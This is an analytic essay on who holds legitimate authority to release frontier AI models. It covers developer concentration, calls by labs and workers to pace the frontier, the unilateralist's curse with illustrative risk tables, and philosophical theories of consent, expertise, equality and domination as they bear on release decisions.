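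On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the chief sponsors of the three state laws urged the leading developers to voluntarily negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with outside verification. Their own laws could not require this. The sponsors did not offer the framework as a substitute for government action, but they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

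Few companies are in this position because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Nvidia leads the market for these chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in renting them out. A university or small country that disagreed with the big developers' choices could not simply train a comparable model and release it on different terms.

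This concentration ought to make it easier for governments to control releases, so it does not explain why they have left the decision to developers. Ball observes that governments can use the law to keep track of a small number of firms without a huge expansion of the state, and Just Security proposes using the supply of chips to enforce licences for large training runs. Governments could require a handful of companies to get permission far more easily than they could police everyone who uses AI.

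### The case for trusting developers

There are two reasons besides developers' knowledge and speed to leave the decision with them. Rules that look cautious can do harm by keeping useful tools from people who need them. And a government with power over every release could abuse it, whereas a customer refused by one company may be able to buy from another.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* warns that leaving the decision with private developers risks "authority without consequence". It proposes that the more authority an actor has, the more it should bear the consequences of its decisions. By that standard, a developer has too much authority over a hospital abroad, because if criminals use its model to shut the hospital down, the developer's own staff will not be among the patients.

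"Without consequence" is somewhat too strong, because a disastrous release could ruin a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Ball's own proposal depends on companies fearing such suits, because it would shield them from liability for customers' misuse if they accepted oversight by approved private bodies. Still, the company keeps the profits if a risky release goes well, while others bear much of the loss if it goes badly. California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage but caps the fine at $1 million. Victims may sue for more, but they can collect only what the company can pay.

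The paper proposes letting the organisation that uses an AI system decide which consequential actions the system may take. That makes sense for a bank using a model to approve loans. It does not help the hospital, which may never have used the model that attackers use against it. For decisions about dangerous new capabilities, the paper still acknowledges a case for strong control over the developer's end of the process. It therefore makes a good argument that developers bear too few of the consequences of a bad release, but it does not show who should decide on releases instead.

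### Why it is hard to hold back alone

On 28 July 2026, AI employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 people at leading developers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. They mainly worried that companies might soon automate AI research, and that development would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

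Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty AI labs face as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies in this position would both be better off if both slowed down, but both race. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it can take the lead if its rival slows down and avoid falling behind if its rival races.

On 12 September, the chief executives took up the same theme. Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Altman as agreeing on the "need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing "Dario is right". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of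 Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

Amodei and Altman promised less than the headlines suggested. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not stopping training. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This may make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but the evaluators only check and report, and the company still decides when to release a model.

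ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. It lists competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Competition law may be another, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but The Business Times found it unclear whether regulators would allow a coordinated slowdown.

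There are reasons to be sceptical of companies that ask others to restrain them. A company that is ahead loses little if everyone slows down together. Truthout adds that government-backed pacing could make the same few firms indispensable, because officials would rely on them to define the dangers and write the rules. The companies have also shown that they can hold back alone, at least briefly. Anthropic kept Mythos-level capabilities off general sale for two months and OpenAI paused work on Astra, and both stayed in business even though they had reason to expect rivals to catch up.

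Competition has made restraint expensive and brief, but not impossible. A careful company's bigger problem is that it cannot make others hold back. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives appealing to governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field. Meta has not joined them. According to Semafor, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to the July statement on the grounds that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants a public agency with the power to block dangerous releases, while Meta rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could make the US lose its lead.

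### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were careful and none cared about profit, the public would still face a problem, because each developer could release a model without the others' agreement. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, and the person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits.

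Imagine that *n* developers have each built a similar model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the evidence and has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that release is acceptable. A single developer therefore correctly holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases the model is what remains:

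1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five developers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the risk that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. To bring the risk for five developers down to 10%, each would have to be wrong only about 2% of the time. Commercial pressure makes errors more likely. If it raised each developer's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the risk with five developers would be about 67%.

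Nobody knows the true error rates, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows. They also rest on the assumption that one release does all the damage, which is roughly right for open weights. It is too pessimistic for a hosted model, because the developer or the Commission could withdraw the model before much harm occurred.

Letting any of the five stop a release would reduce this risk but make the opposite mistake more likely. Suppose now that the model would do more good than harm, and that each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If all must agree to release it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Patients might then wait years for a useful medical tool because one committee misread a test.

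| Rule for five independent judges, each wrong 10% of the time | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that a good model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can block it | 0.001% | 41% |

The present system resembles the first row. Defenders of private authority are right that it rarely suppresses a good model, because all the developers would have to make the same mistake. But it also makes the release of a harmful model much more likely. A binding majority vote would greatly reduce that risk and suppress good models only slightly more often, but no developer is currently bound by the others' votes.

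Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, even if nobody forces them to. A developer that finds four equally competent rivals have held back a similar model should consider whether they saw a risk it missed. In practice, it may suspect that they were slow, or that they exaggerated the danger as a way to advertise their products, as Altman suggested of Anthropic in April.

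These risks change if developers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely because they hire from one another and use similar tests. If all five always reached the same verdict, the risk when any developer can release alone would fall from 41% to 10%, the same as with one developer. But the risk under a majority vote would rise from 0.9% to 10%, so the vote would add no protection. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the rest, the risk would be about 25% when any developer can release alone and 5% under a majority vote.

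A committee of developers would therefore protect the public less than the table suggests. To get most of the benefit of a vote, it would need members who could see the evidence and were likely to make different mistakes, so it would have to include people who do not work for the companies or depend on the same tests.

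## Is releasing a model a political act or an ordinary business decision?

A company that sells a lawful product, such as a car, normally answers only to its customers, its owners and the courts. Outsiders have a claim to a say in the release of a frontier model only if it differs from an ordinary sale. A decision is political, in this sense, if the people it affects are entitled to ask who gave the decision-maker the right to make it, even if it turns out well.

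### The argument that release is political

The argument has four premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model changes what other people can know and do.
2. It exposes people to risks that they cannot avoid by declining to use the model.
3. It settles disputes about values on which reasonable people differ.
4. Anyone who does these things to others on a large scale needs their authorisation, however good the results.

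If all four are true, a developer has no right to release a frontier model on its own authority.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City*, defines power as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Releasing a model can affect all three. A model that is good at hacking gives attackers new options and worsens a hospital's prospects, while a popular chatbot influences what its users believe. Developers can also remove options. Meta's virtual world, for example, uses software to prevent users from groping one another's avatars, rather than just forbidding it. Lazar sees the same kind of power when a company trains a model to refuse requests. He adds that technology often harms people by giving others power over them. A release can do this to people who have never dealt with the developer, for example by helping a criminal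 gang attack a hospital.

Disputes about values are hard to avoid, even for a company with good intentions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) observes that governments and leading AI companies often promise to serve the public interest, which hides how much people disagree about what that requires. A developer that gives democratic countries early access to a cyber model so that they can repair their systems must decide which countries are democratic, and what to do about an ally whose government has started jailing its opponents. If an elected president and an army both claim to run a country and both ask for access, the developer can help one of them or refuse both, but refusing both favours whichever is already stronger. Foreign ministers also make such judgements, but voters can remove them from office.

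The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Lazar argues that even if one person always uses his power over three others well, the three remain exposed to the risk that he will change his mind, are not his equals, and have no part in deciding the terms on which they live. So it matters how he uses his power and whether he has a right to it, as well as what he uses it for. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. Anthropic's criterion for choosing Glasswing partners has the same weakness.

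Lazar makes an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something terrible. Anthropic could fairly claim that April 2026 was an emergency, since no public body was ready to decide who should have Mythos Preview. But Lazar thinks such cases should be rare, and Anthropic now routinely reserves some models for vetted organisations.

However, the argument has a gap. Lazar holds *governing* power to the highest standards, and by governing he means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. He developed the theory for systems that connect people, such as social networks and search engines. A developer that hosts a model governs its users in this sense, because it writes rules for them, builds the rules into filters and cuts off people who break them. But it does not obviously govern a hospital that has never used the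 model.

*Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen's (2023) reply to Lazar, offers one way to close the gap. Jørgensen would start with the people subject to power and ask what options they need to avoid oppression. On this approach, people can suffer an injustice even when power is spread among many actors and no single one is governing them. The approach suits an industry in which several developers release similar models and each can say that its release made little difference.

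### The argument that it is ordinary commerce

Nobody has to use Claude, and a customer who dislikes its filters can try a competitor. Ovadya and colleagues describe a "libertarian critique" of democratic control, which holds that people should make their own choices about AI. On this view, a release gives people another option, and a vote to stop it would let some people restrict what others may buy.

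Most important inventions also reached the public without a vote. Lazar begins his lecture with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that steam and electricity had changed how people live together more than anything before them. The remark also supports the opposing view that release is an ordinary business decision, because no electorate approved the steam engine. If changing society were enough to make an invention political, people should have voted on the telephone and the web as well.

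The history of steam helps developers less than it first appears, though. After boiler explosions killed many steamboat passengers, the US Congress still left the invention to private business, but it passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852 that introduced inspections and, eventually, licences for engineers.

The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about what majorities would do with more control. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, whose Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything that gets built, it probably won't allow the mosque. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which a majority imposes its values on everyone, and contrasts it with a pluralist kind that lets people with very different values live together. He sees the same danger in AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily,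 but Americans also tend to think AI will make society worse. Masley thinks it would be wrong to ban a product that a quarter of people like because half the population hates it.

This is a good argument against letting majorities decide which products other people may use. But it works for the mosque because it does not endanger the neighbours. Masley accepts that some AI does, and compares it with nuclear weapons. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get them. He also thinks people may demand unusual measures to stop AI from making powerful weapons easy to obtain, or from concentrating wealth and power in the companies that build it. Masley and Lazar would probably disagree about who should control an ordinary chatbot, but much less about who should control a model that could help someone build a weapon.

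### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for wider participation is weak because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. He also argues that such participation would duplicate existing institutions, take resources in a way that leads to injustices, and create moral oversights of its own. He thinks it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

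Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply directly to Himmelreich in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. According to them, he accepts that power needs democratic legitimacy if it coerces people or has a pervasive impact on their lives, but denies that AI has such an impact by itself, because it always operates inside an institution that already had the power. They respond that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms. Even if Himmelreich is right, his point hardly helps the developer of a frontier model, because the developer is the institution that holds the power, and no electorate controls it.

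Wielinga and Buijsman reply to the duplication objection by pointing out that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring AI systems to watermark their output, for example, would not mean the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI if the translations were watermarked. This reply could also justify public control over many ordinary business decisions, since every law leaves companies free to do things that matter to somebody, such as closing a factory. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore limit it to cases of domination, in which some people determine the conditions under which others act without giving them any control in return. But they admit it is unclear how much influence counts as domination, so their reply does not settle which releases need a public decision.

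They also argue that having a say is valuable even when it does not improve the result. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the division fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of the groups kept it as it was. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not have this effect. People may value being heard for its own sake, or they may have found that they could not improve on the algorithm.

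Himmelreich's worry about resources is harder to answer. The people with the most to lose often have the least time and money to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying them, which would help with a few major decisions each year but could not work for every change to every model.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so his argument does not support companies that want to decide alone. A regulator that answered to parliament, and whose approval was required to release dangerous models, would fit his view better than either a mass vote or the present system.

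Another philosopher, Annette Zimmermann, addresses the fear that democracies would decide badly in *How to really democratize AI*. She grants that they can be slow, capricious and vulnerable to misinformation, but thinks that control by corporate boards is worse and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions. Her essay does not give evidence that boards make worse decisions about releases. But she does not need any to reject one common defence of the companies, which is that they act democratically because they operate in democratic countries. Operating in a democracy does not give a company the right to make public decisions, just as it does not give a bank the right to set taxes.

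### Risks that people never agreed to

Drivers choose to accept some risk, but they also impose risk on pedestrians, who did not choose it and cannot avoid it by refusing to drive. Releasing an AI model that is good at hacking similarly puts patients at risk, even if their hospital has never bought an AI model. The users' free choice to use the model does not show that these patients accepted the danger.

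Requiring consent from everyone exposed to even the slightest risk would be far too strict, because nobody could then drive or light a stove in a block of flats. For AI, it would let any one of billions of people block a release. Philosophers have therefore looked for a weaker requirement. Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of those exposed. Traffic roughly meets this test, since pedestrians rely on ambulances and deliveries, many of them also drive, and everyone follows the same traffic laws.

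Releasing a frontier model meets this condition only partly. The patient may benefit from medicines or safer software that AI helped produce. But the developer exposes the patient to a danger the patient cannot impose in return, and they have no equivalent of traffic laws that both helped make.

The number of people exposed also matters. Suppose a release raises the yearly risk of death by one in ten million for each of a billion people. None of them would notice such a small change, but on average 100 more people would die each year. If a city council made a decision with that effect, people would expect to be able to question the councillors and vote them out.

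A vote would not amount to consent either, because someone who votes against a release and loses hasn't agreed to the risk. But she has had the same influence as everyone else over a decision that had to be the same for all of them, and that is a reasonable substitute when individual consent is impossible.

### Three kinds of release

An update that makes a model slightly better at formatting spreadsheets puts no third parties at risk, and customers who dislike it can complain or leave. Lazar's theory does not require a vote on such an update. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he writes that the standards can be very permissive when little is at stake. Developers update their models almost weekly, so requiring public approval for each change would waste people's time.

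A technically small update can have large effects. If a company adjusted how its chatbot discusses elections, each user might notice little difference, but the change could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lazar makes this point about social media, where promoting or demoting one person's post matters little but the platform's overall policy can affect a whole democracy. Somebody therefore has to decide which updates are important. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes ways to divide such work, assigning some cases or steps to experts and others to democratic procedures. But if developers decide which updates are important, they can keep a decision away from the public by calling it minor.

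A model with strong cyber capabilities is very different, because people who never use it cannot escape the risk. Withholding it can also put people at risk. If a company gives a powerful cyber tool to only some defenders, the rest may become more exposed, because attackers who find the favoured organisations harder to break into can turn to them. Declining to sell someone a car, by contrast, normally leaves her no worse off than before. Whatever the developer of such a model decides, it affects how much danger other people face, and they have no say in the decision. The case for treating the decision as political is therefore very strong, and Masley's defence of unpopular products does not count against it.

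Open weights are harder to classify. The developer no longer controls how people use the model, so in one way it has less power over them than if it hosted the model, and by Lazar's definition it has stopped governing them. Communities with different values can adapt the model to suit themselves, which is close to Masley's hope that each will have powerful models of its own. But the developer has also made an irreversible choice on behalf of everyone the model might harm. Open weights are less political than a hosted model if continuing control over users is what makes a release political, but open weights with dangerous capabilities are more political if what matters is exposing people to danger without their agreement.

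The better test of whether a release is political is whether it endangers people who have not agreed to the risk. By that test, the company can decide on the spreadsheet update itself, and the telephone did not need a public vote, but a hacking model cannot be treated like any other product, whether or not its weights are public. Control over users matters too, but users can often escape it by switching to another company, which would not protect a patient endangered by a released model.

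### Who would be entitled to a say?

The test still does not determine who should take part in the decision. Voting cannot settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Political philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding who should be included.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people should take part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. The principle is appealing for dangerous releases because it gives a patient abroad the same claim to a say as an American.

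The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it also produces a very large electorate. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that who is affected depends on what is decided. A clinic in Peru may never be affected if a developer keeps a model to itself, but criminals may use the model to attack the clinic if the developer publishes the weights. The clinic's right to take part cannot depend on the result, because the developer would then know whom to ask only after it had decided. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

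Giving a vote to everyone who could be affected sounds absurd for a town's bus timetable, but much less so for open weights, which anyone can download and use to attack a computer in any country. About 96% of people live outside the United States, so Americans would be a small minority of the electorate. No existing institution could hold such a vote. A list of affected people would also soon be out of date because, as Cohen and Suzor note, the public for a general-purpose model changes as new uses and effects emerge.

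Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) suggested giving people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision. This would stop a billion people with almost nothing at stake from outvoting those in real danger. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and for an unreleased model, the developer holds most of the evidence.

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a rule binds or coerces. It usually leads to a more familiar electorate, since a state's laws mainly bind the people who live there. But Arash Abizadeh (2008) argued that a state coerces foreigners when it uses force to keep them out, so it owes them a say in how it controls its borders. David Miller replied that closing a border is not coercion, because it only prevents people from doing one particular thing and leaves them other options.

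This dispute applies when governments restrict access to AI. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, customers abroad lost access. Abizadeh's reasoning suggests that these customers had a claim to be heard, and Miller's suggests that they did not. A company's own decision to refuse them service would be even further from coercion, because a company has no police to enforce it.

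A developer commands almost nobody outside its own staff. Its terms of use bind its customers, but they agreed to the terms and can leave. The all-subjected principle therefore gives the strongest claim to a say in the release decision to people who need it least, because they can leave, and gives no claim to the patient, who cannot.

Lazar offers a reason to interpret subjection more broadly. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online city where software makes it impossible to break the rules. Its designers never threaten or punish anyone, because nobody can disobey. They still have enormous power, and it makes sense to ask what gives them the right to it. If subjection includes this kind of control over people's options, a developer's users have a claim wherever they live. The patient still has no claim, because the developer doesn't directly control any of the patient's options.

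| Person | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle, commands only | All-subjected principle, including control over options |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in the United States | Has a say | Weak claim, through the terms of use | Has a say |
| User in Kenya | Has a say | Weak claim, through the terms of use | Has a say |
| Kenyan software maintainer refused early access | Has a say | No say | Arguable, since the developer withheld an option |
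| Patient in Kenya who has never used AI | Has a say | No say | No say |

Americans can vote for politicians who promise to regulate developers under US law, but a patient in Kenya cannot. Europeans can influence the rules for the European market, but those rules do not stop an attacker elsewhere from using a model against a European hospital.

The all-affected principle is more convincing for dangerous releases because it identifies the people whose claims need an answer, though it provides no workable way to count their votes. The all-subjected principle points to electorates that already exist, but most of the people endangered by an American model are outside the American electorate.

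### What companies can do without a mandate

If no suitable electorate exists, companies can help by being open, consulting widely and accepting criticism, but Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that this would not be enough to fill the gap. They say a company can be an "agent of democracy" by strengthening values such as transparency and accountability. To be a "democratic agent", which decides on behalf of others, it would need those people's authorisation.

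People can give that authorisation directly, as European citizens do when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, when a body they have elected delegates power to someone else. Erman and Furendal give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. AI companies have no such mandate, though they have what Erman and Furendal call epistemic authority, because others trust their knowledge, and market authority, because of their economic weight. When they help make rules, they represent only themselves. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's concerns would not become a democratic agent, because nobody had chosen it for the role.

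By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI become better agents of democracy by publishing risk reports and letting in outside evaluators, provided that they are sincere. Erman and Furendal warn that a commitment to democratic values can be "ethics washing", which companies use to win trust. But even a sincere commitment cannot give a company the right to decide for other people.

A company might reply that it has indirect authorisation, because California and New York passed laws that leave releases to developers, after a governor in each state had vetoed or weakened a stricter bill. But the two states only declined to stop developers from deciding how much danger the public should accept. They did not assign developers that task, as countries assigned the Red Cross a particular task by treaty.

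## What would make release authority legitimate?

Suppose a company builds a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals. The company could earn billions by selling access, but its staff test the model carefully, judge the danger correctly and decide not to release it. No law requires this, and nobody outside the company takes part in the decision. Almost everyone would be glad of the decision, but philosophers disagree about whether the company had the right to make it.

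Lazar argues that no one has a right to power without authorisation from the people they govern, even if they follow proper procedures and produce good results. Other philosophers set different conditions, some of which would let the company decide.

### Agreeing to someone's power

An old answer is that power over a person is legitimate if she has freely agreed to it. Consent explains why a surgeon may cut open a patient and a stranger may not. Requiring it also lets people decide what happens to them, whatever others think would be good for them.

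Users give AI companies a weak kind of consent when they accept the terms of service. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up to a made-up social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause. Lazar argues that consent has doubtful force when people do not know what they are agreeing to, and that they must be able to withdraw it. A user can withdraw by closing her account, but a patient endangered by someone else's use of a model does not have that option.

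A strict consent theorist would not object to the company in the example withholding its model, because keeping its own product off the market imposes nothing on anyone. If the same company misjudged the danger and released the model, it would expose patients to a risk they had not accepted. A regulator's order to withhold the model is harder to justify on this view, because the company never agreed to obey the regulator. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The same objection applies to the claim that people accept the risks of AI by carrying on with their lives, since they have nowhere to go to avoid those risks.

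Even real consent may not make an authority legitimate. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz (2003) says that consenting to a wicked government is like promising to do something atrocious, because neither creates the duty that consent or a promise normally would. He agrees with the philosopher Joseph Raz that consent to a government counts only if the government also passes some independent test.

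### Trusting a better judge

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that one person has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by working out for herself what to do. He calls this the service conception of authority.

Hershovitz illustrates it with illness. A man who knows nothing about medicine should follow his doctor, but a sick doctor need not follow his mother's folk remedies. The sick doctor might still do well to follow a slightly less expert colleague, who is not upset about the illness and will judge it with less bias. The company in the example resembles the sick doctor because it knows more about its model than any outsider but also stands to earn billions from a release. A slightly less expert judge with nothing at stake might make a better decision.

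Raz was writing about orders, and a company that releases a model does not give the public any. But his test extends fairly naturally to whether people would do better, by their own reasons, to leave the decision to the company. If its staff reliably judge danger better than anyone else, people would do better to defer to them, and the decision to withhold a model is legitimate. One mistaken release would not necessarily end the company's authority, because the test depends on what is likely to work best rather than on a single outcome. A regulator would have to pass the same test, and answering to voters would not count in its favor.

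A regulator can justify its authority over releases in a way that no single company can, by coordinating all the developers. Someone has to settle which side of the road people drive on, and the state can do this without expertise because it can make everyone follow the same rule. Several developers have suggested that they would slow down if their rivals did. A regulator with power over all of them could help them do so, even if it understood the models less well than they do.

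Hershovitz's main objection is that Raz's test ignores how an authority reaches its decisions. Patients do not care whether a doctor read the research herself or asked a colleague, but citizens do care whether ministers decided in secret, even when they suspect that open debate would have led to a worse decision. Hershovitz thinks ministers who decide in secret fail to respect citizens as people who govern themselves. The same objection applies to the company in the example, however well it protects its neighbours.

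Raz's test also gives different results for different people, since a security researcher has less reason than a hospital manager to defer to the company. Governments face the same difficulty. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff describes "authority gaps", where a state enforces laws that do not morally bind everyone they cover. He suggests that democratic states may have fewer of these gaps if a law's democratic origin can itself create a duty to obey.

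In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, which consent or membership of a community might create. His revised theory limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Critics of private control can appeal to this limit. Patients need a filter that stops attacks much more than they need to choose it themselves, but it is far less obvious that they should let an engineer choose how much danger they live with.

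### Having an equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that an equal say matters in itself. He reasons that people disagree about what is fair and tend to understand their own interests better than other people's, so anyone who settles such a dispute alone will often favour people like himself without meaning to. Even if he avoids this, the others cannot see that he has treated them as equals, whereas an equal vote lets them see this even when they lose.

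Engineers in San Francisco might honestly underestimate how much a delayed release would harm a clinic in Lagos. The clinic could not correct their estimate or know whether it was right. On Christiano's view, the company in the example therefore lacks the right to decide, even if it chooses well. A regulator could have that right if it answered to a legislature that people elected as equals.

Niko Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, defends democracy for the related reason that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. Someone who had as much opportunity as everyone else to influence a decision can accept it without being anyone's inferior. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, points out that this may require very little in practice. Kolodny counts two votes as equal if they would have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming that every pattern of other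 votes is equally likely, and he admits that a gerrymandered system could pass this test. He also thinks people can be inferior only to individuals with whom they have a real relationship, so his theory has trouble with distant victims, such as a patient in Kenya who has no relationship with an AI company's executives.

The main objection to both views is that people have no claim to a share of power over others if they will use it badly. Richard Arneson, who has long defended this position, would judge political arrangements by their results. If a referendum released the hospital-hacking model and people died, the fairness of the vote would be little comfort to their families. On Christiano's view, a majority does lose its authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic freedoms. But an honest mistake about a model would do neither, so he has to accept that a fair vote can carry authority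 even when the result is terrible.

People who are sure that the wrong candidate won an election still normally accept that she may govern. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the quality of democratic decisions cannot fully explain why they have authority. A harder problem for Christiano is deciding who should have an equal vote. He addresses this problem, among others, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), but who belongs to the electorate is still disputed when a model can harm people in any country.

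### Depending on someone's goodwill

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party. Roman writers thought a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because he could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere at will in important choices in her life, even if he never does. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time.

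The company in the example is in much the same position as that employer. It withheld the model this year, but its directors could decide to sell it next year, and patients are safe only as long as the directors keep choosing well. Anthropic's freedom to decide for itself whether to pause has the same weakness.

Kolodny argues that domination defined this way is inescapable, because any group of strangers could in theory band together and overpower you. Pettit replies that a power someone already has is different from one they might acquire. While the model stays on the company's servers, criminals might one day acquire the power to shut down hospitals with it, but the company can already give them that power. If the company publishes the weights, the criminals can shut down hospitals too, and patients are at the mercy of many more people. Publishing a model is a less direct way to interfere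 with someone than firing her, but Pettit also counts the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests as a source of domination.

On this view, goodwill cannot solve the problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks she would be dominated until the law changed, even if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted his power. On Pettit's reading, Kolodny holds that such goodwill and regret could end her subordination. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people just by being there, whether or not anyone notices them. A binding law against dangerous releases would therefore improve a patient's position even if every company would have behaved just as well without it.

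In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson applies similar ideas to the workplace. She calls a boss's rule "private" when the workers under it have no standing to demand reasons or a say. Her remedies include the freedom to leave, legal limits on what bosses may order, and a voice for workers in running the firm. An AI company does not govern patients in Anderson's sense, since it gives them no orders, but its decision to release a model is still private in the way she criticises because the company can treat it as none of the patients' business.

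Lazar rejects the republican ideal. He thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. A company's record therefore matters more on his view, and a firm that had withheld dangerous models for ten years would worry him less than a careless one. Pettit would agree that patients have more to fear from the careless firm, but add that the careful one has the same power over them.

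### Results, votes and procedures

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed a different set of terms to judge the European Union, where officials often make decisions that voters have little control over. He distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what people want, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their shared problems. In 2013 another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials are effective, open, accountable and willing to consult as they turn public input into policy.

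Schmidt argued that public influence over decisions (input) and results that serve the public (output) can each partly make up for weakness in the other, but that good procedures (throughput) cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedures can still damage both. An AI company that publishes long risk reports and invites outside evaluators improves its throughput, but by Schmidt's reasoning it would still need either input or output.

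Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy depends on institutions that give officials lasting reasons to serve the public, such as elections or the professional independence of a central bank. The company in the example got good results, but a single lucky decision does not meet that standard. A company's managers have lasting reasons to serve customers and shareholders, and those reasons only sometimes lead them to protect hospitals.

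These terms help describe a trade-off, but they do not settle how much input a decision needs. Defenders of expert bodies can use "output legitimacy" as a flattering name for good performance. EU officials have a better claim to output legitimacy than an AI company does, because elected governments gave them their powers by treaty.

### Whether people accept the power

Legitimacy also has a sociological sense, which Max Weber treated as a matter of belief. David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that this would let rulers become legitimate through good publicity, and he proposed three conditions instead. The powerful must follow established rules, they must be able to justify those rules by beliefs they share with the people under them, and those people must show their consent through their actions. An AI company with excellent publicity could still fail the second condition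 if the public believed that elected governments should make decisions about public safety.

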